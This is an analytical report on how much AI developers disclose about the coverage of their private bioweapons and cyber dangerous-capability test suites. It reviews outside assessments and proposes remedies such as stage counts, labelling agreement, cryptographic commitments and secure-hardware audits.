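### Anthropic's topic labels in 2025

Anthropic's model reports from 2025 included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge and 23 private cyber challenges. The reports described the biological set in little more than a phrase, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions were about obtaining a pathogen, growing it or releasing it. If the 33 questions were split evenly, there would be six or seven for each of OpenAI's five stages, or fewer than four for each of the nine categories in the bacterial schema.

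The cyber challenges had labels for five topics: web, cryptography, binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs), reverse engineering and network. Hacking competitions use similar headings, so security specialists would recognise them. The labels are also easy to compare with those of other suites, and they reveal almost nothing about the tasks.

The problem is that these are skills, not stages of an attack. An attacker might use web skills at the beginning to get into a company's systems, or at the end to steal records from an internal site. Reverse engineering could help an attacker find a flaw or get past security software. Cryptography doesn't naturally belong to any one stage.

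The topic labels don't show which stage of an attack a challenge tests. Suppose a model solves every web challenge and fails every network one. An attacker using the model might get in and then be stuck, or might have trouble at the start if the network challenges are about scanning a target from outside. A defender would respond quite differently to these two results. The labels also don't cover deceiving an employee or avoiding discovery, which were the subject of about 15 of Google DeepMind's 50 challenges.

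The suite was also small, with 23 challenges across five topics, or fewer than five per topic on average. By the formula used for the locked office, a model that failed all five challenges on a topic could still succeed at up to 45% of similar ones.

### What changed in Anthropic's 2026 reports

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment. Anthropic also began publishing regular Risk Reports, which cover all its models, alongside the system cards for individual models.

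An overall assessment can include evidence that can't be expressed as a score, such as the opinions of experts who have worked with the model. It also makes coverage harder for readers to judge, because they can't tell how much a missing test would have mattered. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so readers at least know which kind of attacker worried the company.

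The August Risk Report has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may therefore have been using a somewhat different definition of CB-2 in September, when it reached the same verdict as in June. Comparing the two verdicts requires the Risk Report as well as the two cards.

The cyber tests named in Anthropic's September card include ExploitBench, ExploitGym, one based on OSS-Fuzz (Google's service for finding bugs in open-source software) and one on version 147 of the Firefox browser. The first two are also in OpenAI's suite, so readers can find their sizes (41 and 869 items) and what they cover in OpenAI's card. Sharing public benchmarks makes coverage much easier to check than it was with 23 private challenges, but it also increases the risk of contamination.

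Using the same benchmarks also leaves both companies with the same gaps in coverage. The tests they both name mostly cover flaws in software. If each company had kept a different private suite, one suite might have covered a stage of an attack that the other missed.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One set of capability tests can therefore serve for both, provided that Anthropic runs it without the safeguards. Mowshowitz discussed an estimate of the working days for one biological exercise. Even without a stated threshold, that estimate is a measure of difficulty, which OpenAI's cards mostly lack.

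### The two companies side by side

This table compares the September reports and adds details from November where they help. The Anthropic rows draw only on the card's executive summary, so a blank there doesn't mean the longer chapters omit the information.

| Domain | Tests | Item counts | Stage mapping | Difficulty | Declared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | 8, plus 2 retiring; at least 3 exploratory ones added in November | 646 questions in the four High tests | "All 5 stages" for 60 questions, with no breakdown | Expert scores for High; thresholds set with expert advice for Critical | Design tests are proxies; more risk pathways to come |
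| OpenAI, chemistry | 0 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Biology takes priority |
| OpenAI, cyber | 6 automated, plus expert-led exercises | 1,377 in five tests | Blank | Milestones in ExploitBench | ExploitBench is not a full browser, and its scores may be inflated |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank; working days for one exercise in November | Uncertainty about the CB-2 verdict |
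| Anthropic, cyber | At least 4 | Blank; OpenAI gives 41 and 869 for two of them | Blank | Blank | Blank |

OpenAI fills most of the columns but gives the least information in the stage column. It reports that it asked 646 questions about biology, but not how many of them concerned formulation.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither company uses these suites to argue that its best model is harmless, so the details missing from the reports matter mainly for the levels the models have not reached, which are CB-2 for Anthropic and Critical biological capability for OpenAI.

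The Anthropic Risk Report from August lists what one of its assessments leaves out. Its chapter on misaligned models has a section on limitations and another headed "Considerations outside the scope of this section". A similar list beside each biological and cyber suite would save readers much of the work of comparing labels and counts.

### The reasons for leaving details out

OpenAI gives several reasons for secrecy, some of which will last longer than others. Two are unlikely to expire soon. Citing the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI withholds its biological scenarios as possible information hazards, though it has shown them to selected outsiders for feedback. It also keeps the findings of the November red teaming private because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

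For cyber tests, OpenAI does not name the browser and operating system that its model broke into, or the software in Sandbox Bench, because the makers may not have fixed the flaws. This reason weakens once the makers have fixed them and users have installed the updates. OpenAI could then publish the names, and outsiders could check how well protected the targets were.

Anthropic discusses its redactions in the August Risk Report, under the heading "Redaction scope and transparency", so someone who reads only a new model's system card could easily miss the discussion.

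OpenAI's reasons concern scenarios, dangerous ideas and unfixed software. They don't apply to a count of questions at each stage, and the names of the five stages have been public since at least 2025. OpenAI could report how many of the test's 60 questions belong to each stage, and how many of those the model refused, without revealing anything about the questions' content to an attacker.

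## What outside reviewers found from published descriptions

Several groups have looked for gaps in companies' testing, most using only model reports and other public documents. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues compared four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. For the study in Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, they listed both the number of participants and their expertise as "not specified". They could still tell that all four studies concerned access to information, an early part of an attack. They recommended that researchers analyse the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities.

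Later reviewers had longer model reports to work with, but missing details still stopped them at many points.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined the model cards of eight developers. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run biological tests. Meta reported testing but gave almost no details. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

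Benchmarks that software can grade made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were SecureBio's VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench (a set of questions about biology research). Their designers had published papers describing them, often with example questions, so Ho and Berg could examine what the benchmarks measured. In ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that the planted errors resembled real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They could not have raised either objection knowing only that the test covered "laboratory protocols".

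Ho and Berg found that models had overtaken human experts on most public benchmarks. Low scores had been fairly reassuring, but it was hard to know what high scores meant for real attacks. The best score on the VCT was 43.8%, so models still had room to improve. Anthropic's model card had called the test saturated because the model beat the expert average, but Ho and Berg could see from the published scores that this was probably a mistake.

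Ho and Berg could do much less with the private tests, and wrote that they had to take the companies' word for most of them. The clearest example is a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without Claude Opus 4. People who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme or the highest possible score. The threshold might have been sensible if scores could go above 100%, but no model could have reached it if the maximum was 100%. Ho and Berg could not tell which was the case, although publishing the maximum score would hardly have helped an attacker.

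Ho and Berg found two likely gaps without seeing any private tasks. The first was hands-on laboratory skill, which people learn by doing and which written tests and text-based trials can't measure. They could identify this gap from the format of the tests alone. The second was access to laboratories and equipment. They thought the acquisition trial might cover part of this but couldn't be sure without more detail.

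Neither gap settles how dangerous the models are. Ho and Berg noted that virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But because the tests could not rule out that possibility, they thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards.

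### The STREAM comparison of three model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which came out after all three reports. For most tests, two of them independently judged whether the report met each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three reviewers then discussed the disagreements and voted on the few they couldn't resolve. For lack of time, only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report, but all three reviewed it afterwards. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

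STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, counts as one. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven. For most individual tests, the reports met far fewer than 16. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, while Google DeepMind's met no more than five of 19 for any test.

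None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The missing examples matter most for private tests. From Anthropic's description of its 33 questions on bioweapons, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether it had to give a summary or fine technical detail. One redacted example might have made this clear, but a count of questions at each attack stage would not have done so.

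### One virology test in two answer formats

OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, had both scored 59% on the VCT, so o3 appeared to be no better at solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a much harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio ran both models in that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

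The nine-point gap equals about 29 of the VCT's 322 questions, and chance would rarely produce one that large. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest level the easier format could measure. The question sets also differed slightly, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test.

A reader who knew only that the test covered virology troubleshooting would have concluded that o3 had made no progress. Knowing the number of questions or the attack stage would not have corrected this, since both are the same in either format. OpenAI stated the format but did not explain how its choice might affect the results. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have compared the two in detail.

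The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues also added human expert scores from papers about the same tests. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the VCT, because the experts took the harder format and the model took the easier one.

### Verdicts without thresholds

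In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined whether the results in the biology and cyber sections of reports from the same three companies supported their conclusions. OpenAI had reported that o3 matched or beat experts on three of its four biological tests and was close to saturating the fourth. But OpenAI judged that the model fell just short of giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what scores would have changed that judgment.

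Anthropic published even less detail about Claude Opus 4's cyber results. For one group of three simulated networks, it reported only that the model had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have done well, but could not tell how well. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities.

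Outsiders could check how thoroughly a company had brought out a model's abilities only where someone else had run the same test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on part of RE-Bench, a public set of AI research tasks, while Anthropic reported 0.21 for the same model and part. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Anthropic's tests understated what the model could do. Google DeepMind raised its own score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

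These examples concern AI research, but the same choices affect scores in biology and cybersecurity. With a private test, outsiders usually have only the company's own score. Stein-Perlman concluded that public information was not enough to check elicitation systematically.

### The Future of Life Institute's side-by-side lists

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, with evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff worked from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered.

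The index shows in parallel columns what each company tested for its leading model, which makes it easier to notice when one company tests something that another does not. For instance, Meta's cyber tests for Muse Spark include social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), but the entries for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 list no test of it. Google DeepMind tested whether its model could manipulate people's beliefs. The institute found no such test in OpenAI's report, and no tests of AI research ability in xAI's.

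For all nine, the companies had published no controlled trial of whether people could do more harm with the model than without it. Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, so people who read only the later report might not have realised that the company had dropped this type of evidence.

Comparing lists over time can also show a gap closing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that neither Anthropic nor outside testers had done chemical testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The July 2026 entry for Opus 4.7 includes two chemistry experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model, alongside nine biology experts, though two experts could probably cover only a small part of chemistry.

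Even a question count can help reviewers spot a discrepancy. The Future of Life Institute says the virology test in the GPT-5.5 report has 350 questions, while SecureBio says the VCT has 322. OpenAI probably used a different version, but readers can't tell what the other 28 questions were about.

The institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume they were true. It also had trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek's entries are "Not Mentioned" for every kind of dangerous capability, which could mean that it ran no tests or published none. One panel member complained that companies did not discuss how they chose which risks to test.

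OpenAI said in its survey response that outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company was already using it widely internally. However complete those tests were, they came too late to inform the decision to start that use. Test descriptions would not normally show this gap.

### Does private sharing do the same job?

Companies can reply that outsiders do see the details privately. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes and private evaluators provide "an additional layer of validation", and that it reports their findings where possible. Specialists with access to a model can also run their own tests, which people who only read the model report cannot do.

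Reed and colleagues accept that companies share many details this way, but argue that a wider group of reviewers would still help because the methods are new and testing before release can be rushed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5.5 for more than three weeks.

A review by METR shows what outside reviewers can find when given private access. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained one of them further to make it as dangerous as possible and estimate what an attacker could do with it. Repeating this work would have been expensive for outside reviewers, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and records of the test runs with them. METR (2025) noticed that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biological tests where performance had not passed the expert baseline. Whether a model had reached OpenAI's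 High threshold might therefore have depended on that one test, so METR recommended extra checks of it.

OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. A member of the public might have raised the same concern after reading the scores in the finished model card, but by then OpenAI had released the models.

OpenAI explained in the model card which recommendations it had followed, but it also reviewed METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A company can also fix a gap after a private review without readers learning that the gap existed.

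Government testing can be even less visible. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the US and UK institutes, prefer to keep some of their findings private. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards report about outside tests. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of an independent review of the company's own dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine leading models in the 2026 index. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether they followed their own safety frameworks, which may include little about what the tests cover.

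Readers also need to know who the reviewers were. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. SecureBio's rules for its own assessments address part of this problem. Developers may not redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that companies could give evaluators full internal reports, redacting only sensitive details that are not central to the results.

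Private sharing can improve the tests before release, which is sometimes more important than informing other readers. But it doesn't let those readers judge coverage unless the reviewers publish what they checked and what was missing.

### SecureBio's defence of imperfect tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to critics who say that tests on a computer don't measure the real obstacles to an attack. It ranks these tests above theoretical arguments but below trials in which people do laboratory work with and without AI. Actual attacks or near misses would be stronger evidence still, though it might be hard to prove that AI had made the difference.

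The case for the middle rank is mostly practical. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Evaluators can run the benchmark on every new model, but a trial's results may be out of date within months. SecureBio proposes using the two together. If people in a trial failed at some step because the AI gave bad advice, evaluators could write a test question about that step and see whether the next model answers it correctly.

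This is a good answer to the complaint that current tests leave out hands-on skill, because no company could afford a large trial for every release. It does not address the complaint about missing detail. SecureBio accepts that the closer a test is to a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, and the less outsiders can check it. SecureBio thinks sharing details privately with auditors reduces this problem only a little.

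SecureBio also argues that tests are useful for ruling out danger, since a model that clearly lacks certain knowledge probably doesn't pose the corresponding risk. But it warns that wrongly ruling out a biological risk could do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Sorting the gaps

The table sorts the main gaps and errors by what people needed in order to find them. It includes a configuration mistake in AISI's cyber tests that let models skip a stage.

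| What people needed | Gap or error | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of categories or formats | No test of hands-on laboratory skill | Ho and Berg |
| A description of categories or formats | No chemical tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Future of Life Institute |
| A description of categories or formats | No controlled trials with people for nine leading models | Future of Life Institute |
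| A public benchmark or published scores | Unrealistic errors in ProtocolQA | Ho and Berg |
| A public benchmark or published scores | An answer format that hid o3's progress on the VCT | Reed and colleagues |
| A public benchmark or published scores | No human comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reed and colleagues |
| A public benchmark or published scores | A possibly understated score on AI research tasks | Stein-Perlman |
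| Private access | Heavy reliance on ProtocolQA for the gpt-oss decision | METR |
| Private access | An untested stage in the Zero Energy range | AISI |
| A direct answer from the company | Outside testing that finished after wide internal use | Future of Life Institute |

Reviewers working from descriptions alone found only large gaps, such as a whole subject or type of test that was missing. None identified a missing attack stage inside a private suite. That is weak evidence that the suites are complete, because the companies had not published the counts by stage that would have revealed such a gap.

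The problems in the second group were mostly about what a score meant, and reviewers did not always need the questions to find them. Reed and colleagues found the problem with the VCT results from the answer format and scores that SecureBio had published. A company with a private test could allow the same kind of check by publishing the format, the experts' scores and the scores of its earlier models, all from the same version of the test.

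## Which gaps a category description shows and which it hides

Whether outsiders can find a gap in a private suite depends on the kind of gap and on what the evaluators published. This table lists seven kinds.

| Gap | What would reveal it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | A list of categories | OpenAI's chemical rating, which rests on biological tests |
| Thin cell | The number of tasks in each cell | LatchBio's two evaluations on filoviruses |
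| Untested skill inside a filled cell | A finer taxonomy, or redacted examples | SecureBio's screening task, which tests getting past software but not the wider procedure |
| Untested links between steps | A note of which tasks build on the model's own earlier work | SecureBio's protein-design test, where evaluators supply finished designs for one step |
| Missing difficulty level | A joint table of category and difficulty | Google DeepMind's 12 hard challenges, which might all test one skill |
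| Missing type of attacker | The attacker's skills, money and time | LatchBio's suite, which describes no attacker |
| Wrong label | Nothing, unless someone checks the tasks | AISI's Zero Energy range, where a mistake let models skip a stage |

Readers can spot a missing category only if they have another list to compare with the published one. For example, they can compare OpenAI's five biological stages with the Frontier Model Forum's six.

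Links between stages are harder to describe, because counting the tasks for each stage doesn't show whether any task connects one stage to the next. For each pair of consecutive stages, evaluators could also report the number of tasks in which a model has to use its own output from the first stage in the second. An attack with five stages in sequence has four such links, so this would add only four numbers. If one of them were zero, readers would know that the suite never tests that link.

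### Describing the attacker

Companies often describe attackers vaguely in the safety policies that their tests are meant to serve. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. The most specific, from the coding-model company Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Other companies used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker for either cyber attacks or weapons.

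Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers state the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly includes the kind of user a test represents, such as a typical, specialised or malicious one.

These details also affect how to interpret a score. Zhang asks whether five or 100 attempts is closer to the number an attacker could make. Google DeepMind let Gemini 3 Pro try each hacking challenge 75 times, which makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying but would make less sense for a novice who can't tell which of 75 answers about a laboratory procedure is right.

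The Frontier Model Forum reserves full threat models for trusted networks. But most of Zhang's six attributes describe the attacker rather than the attack route, so developers could probably publish them with little risk.

### Skills hidden inside a cell

A cell can contain many tasks and still miss some of the skills that belong in it, as the lock tasks in the burglary example missed badge readers. Suppose *k* equally important skills belong in a cell, and evaluators draw *n* tasks at random, each of which tests one skill. Each task has a 1 − 1/*k* chance of missing a given skill, so the chance that all *n* miss it is (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. This is also the expected share of skills left untested.

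| Tasks in the cell | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 40 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 13% |

With ten skills and 20 tasks, the expected untested share is 12%, or a little more than one skill. The chance that the tasks cover all ten is only about 21%. If each of OpenAI's five stages involved ten skills, the expected untested share would be about 28%, even if its 60 troubleshooting questions had been split evenly between the stages.

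The formula assumes that evaluators draw tasks at random, which they don't. If each of 20 tasks has a 50% chance of testing one favourite skill, and the other nine skills share the rest equally, the expected share of skills left untested rises from 12% to 29%. If evaluators instead list the ten skills and write two tasks for each, they will leave none untested.

Tasks that need several skills at once increase coverage, but if a model fails such a task, readers can't tell which skill it lacked. The formula counts a skill as tested after a single task, which is far too little evidence to show that a model lacks it. Skills are also rarely equally important, so an untested skill may be the one an attacker needs most.

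The biggest difficulty is that readers don't know *k*, which depends on how finely someone divides the subject. For example, opening a lock with a key and getting past a badge reader could be one skill or two. Evaluators could help by listing the skills each cell is meant to cover, then publishing how many are on the list and how many have at least one task. "Getting through the door: six skills listed, four tested" would tell readers much more about coverage than "eight tasks", without naming the missing skills.

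### What exam boards do

Schools have a similar problem with exams. Pupils must not see the questions in advance, but teachers and parents need to know that the exam covers the syllabus. Many US states therefore publish a test blueprint showing how many questions cover each topic. Federal guidance from 2015 requires states to have detailed blueprints and evidence that their tests match what pupils are supposed to learn (Forte, 2017, *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems*).

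Much of that evidence comes from panels of people who know the subject and are allowed to see the questions. In the method developed by the education researcher Norman Webb, the panel first agrees how demanding each learning goal is, on a scale from simple recall to extended thinking. Each member then reads the questions alone and records which goal each one fits best and how demanding it is. Webb, in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, sets four main tests for the results. (A "standard" here is a broad area of learning, and its objectives are the specific goals within it.)

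| Criterion | Acceptable level | Related gap in a dangerous-capability suite |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | At least six questions for each standard | Missing category or thin cell |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | At least half the questions are as demanding as the objectives they test | Missing difficulty level |
| Range of knowledge | At least half of a standard's objectives have a question | Untested skill inside a filled cell |
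| Balance of representation | An index of at least 0.7 | Tasks concentrated on a few skills |

The same procedure would work well for dangerous-capability tests. A panel of vetted experts who had not written the tasks could label each one by stage, skill and difficulty, and the evaluators could publish the panel's counts beside their own. A large difference between the two would suggest that tasks had been mislabelled. Forte describes a similar check for exams, which compares each topic's share of the marks in the blueprint with its share according to the panel. Forte also recommends reporting the percentage of questions that match any learning goal at all, because a test can meet Webb's minimum of six and still contain many irrelevant questions.

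Webb's thresholds would not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. Webb chose six questions as enough to sort pupils, with moderate consistency, by whether they have mastered a topic. If a model fails all six tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, by the formula used for the locked office. Testing half of the objectives may be reasonable for an exam, but a suite that skipped half of the relevant skills could not show that a model is safe. Webb's later paper, *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, describes the acceptable levels as pragmatic decisions and leaves open how much alignment is good enough.

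The balance index is more promising, because it measures unevenness without showing which objective has the most questions. It is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each objective's share of the questions and an equal share. If OpenAI's 60 questions were split evenly between the five stages, the index would be 1. If one stage had 56 questions and the others had one each, it would be about 0.27. But the index leaves out any objective with no questions, so a suite with 30 questions on each of two stages and none on the other three would also score 1. Evaluators would therefore also have to publish the number of stages with no questions.

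Exam boards also have the advantage of an existing syllabus. There is no official list of everything an attacker might do, so a panel can confirm that the tasks fit the blueprint and still miss whatever the blueprint left out. Forte warns that someone also has to check that the blueprint itself is sensible. For weapons tests, the few people qualified to do this may be the ones who wrote it.

### Checking labels that outsiders can't see

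The simplest check is for the evaluators to have two people label every task independently, then publish how often the two agreed. Suppose two security consultants sort the 20 burglary tasks into the four stages and agree on 16, or 80%. Some of that agreement would be luck, because two people assigning stages at random, in the same proportions as the original table, would agree on about 29.5% of tasks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.80 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295), or about 0.72.

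Publishing an agreement figure reveals nothing about the tasks, and a low figure is a clear sign that the counts are unreliable. A high figure is less conclusive, because two labellers with the same training can make the same mistake. Having one labeller from outside the organisation would help. Reed and colleagues used a similar method to compare model reports with STREAM, though they were judging reports rather than secret tasks.

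An outside organisation can also vouch for the labels, and STREAM allows such attestations in place of sensitive details. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and has published how it applies the standard. It discloses its funding and which versions of a model it could use, keeps control of its own analysis, and states whether its access was good enough. It also plans to state which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

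These rules give readers good reasons to trust the evaluator, but SecureBio's description of them doesn't include checking a suite's labels or looking for missing stages. SecureBio also writes many of the tests it runs, so although it is independent of OpenAI, it is not an independent judge of its own categories. An attestation would be more useful for judging coverage if a second evaluator read the tasks and reported how many labels it would change.

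SecureBio also gives developers only overall summary scores, so that they can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do well on them. This practice works against detailed coverage reports. It is a sensible precaution for a cell with one or two tasks, where a score would nearly reveal the individual results, but a score for a group of 30 tasks would be much less useful to a developer trying to cheat.

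### Committing to a fixed list of tasks

Evaluators could also use a cryptographic commitment to prove that they had not changed the task list after seeing the results. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, compare a commitment to a locked box. The evaluator puts each task in a box and hands the boxes over but keeps the keys, so nobody else can see inside and the evaluator can't swap the contents. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls these two properties "hiding" and "binding".

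An auditor can then choose some boxes at random and ask for the keys. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if 100 randomly chosen items are all good, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the suite is good, with about a 0.6% chance of error. To check coverage, evaluators would put each task and its label in the same box, and the auditor would count an item as good if the label fitted the task.

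The auditor and the evaluator could still secretly agree on which items to open. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system designed to prevent this. The evaluator registers a coded fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public source then issues an unpredictable random number, which determines the items the evaluator must open. Anyone who receives the opened items and the servers' signed receipts can check that the evaluator opened the right items. For hazardous tasks, the evaluator could presumably give the opened items only to vetted reviewers.

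The system also has to stop evaluators from trying again until they get a favourable sample. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which 100 will be opened. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten bad items, but an evaluator who can make five draws and show only the best has an 88% chance of hiding them all. To prevent this, NoCherry has the auditor and evaluator agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server will accept only one list under that name.

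Dangerous-capability suites are often much smaller, which makes sampling less effective. If five of 50 tasks have wrong labels, reviewers who open five at random have only a 42% chance of finding at least one error. They would have to open 20 to raise this to 93%, and with so few tasks it would be simpler for a vetted panel to read them all. The commitment would still be useful as proof that the panel read the tasks the model later faced, but only if the evaluator also proves that it used the committed list in the test. Otherwise, as Rajore and colleagues point out, it could show the auditor a good suite and run a poor one.

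Committing to test items takes little computing time; Karamuk and colleagues' software committed to 100,000 in a fifth of a second. However, they used three local servers to test how servers agree on a sample, and they did not use a real suite of dangerous tasks.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests going further with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An evaluator might prove that its committed list has 12 tasks labelled "formulation" without revealing any of them. The proof would confirm the count, but the count would include any mislabelled tasks.

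None of these methods can reveal what the evaluators never wrote a task for. Karamuk and colleagues say that a sample shows the quality of the committed items, "not that nothing was left out".

### Running the test inside secure hardware

Evaluators may also worry that a developer will see their tasks during the test or submit a different model from the one it releases. Secure hardware can address both problems by running the test in a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't inspect, then issuing a signed certificate of what it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Its certificate ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the tasks.

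They tried it with a compressed version of the fairly small model Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They ran it on ordinary processors, which cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a normal graphics processor. Secure graphics processors have largely removed this extra cost. When Rajore and colleagues ran a model of similar size on one, each item took only about 1% longer.

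Getting organisations to agree has been a bigger obstacle than computing speed. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. Participants spent the rest preparing and approving the code, even though they were all on the same call.

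The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in secure hardware. The Singapore institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI used prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Google could not see the prompts, and the testers could not see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the approach to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

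Secure hardware could improve coverage indirectly, because a government might be more willing to run a test based on classified knowledge if the developer couldn't see the test. But the hardware does little to help outsiders judge coverage, because they still can't read the tasks and have to trust the company that made it. The certificate would also be just as valid if the tasks were mislabelled, for example if every lock task in the burglary suite had the label "alarms".

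### Could the description help an attacker?

Even an accurate description might do some harm. If a developer published a model's score at every stage of a biological attack, an attacker could see where the model would help most. An attacker might also infer from a list of gaps which routes nobody had tested, and guess that the safeguards were weaker there.

Institutes disagree or are undecided about what to publish and what to withhold. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding things such as weapons and cyber datasets. The international network of institutes discussed what evaluators should share when their methods might help others reproduce dangerous capabilities, but left the question open.

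Counts seem much safer to publish than scores. The number of tasks at each stage mostly reflects what the evaluators chose to write, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about what the model can do. A score for each stage reveals more, but someone with access to the model could learn much of the same by asking it questions, so the score mainly saves that person time, which is the kind of help Bostrom warned about. The risk is probably greatest when the model scores far higher on one stage than on the others, or when a stage's name is specific enough to suggest a method.

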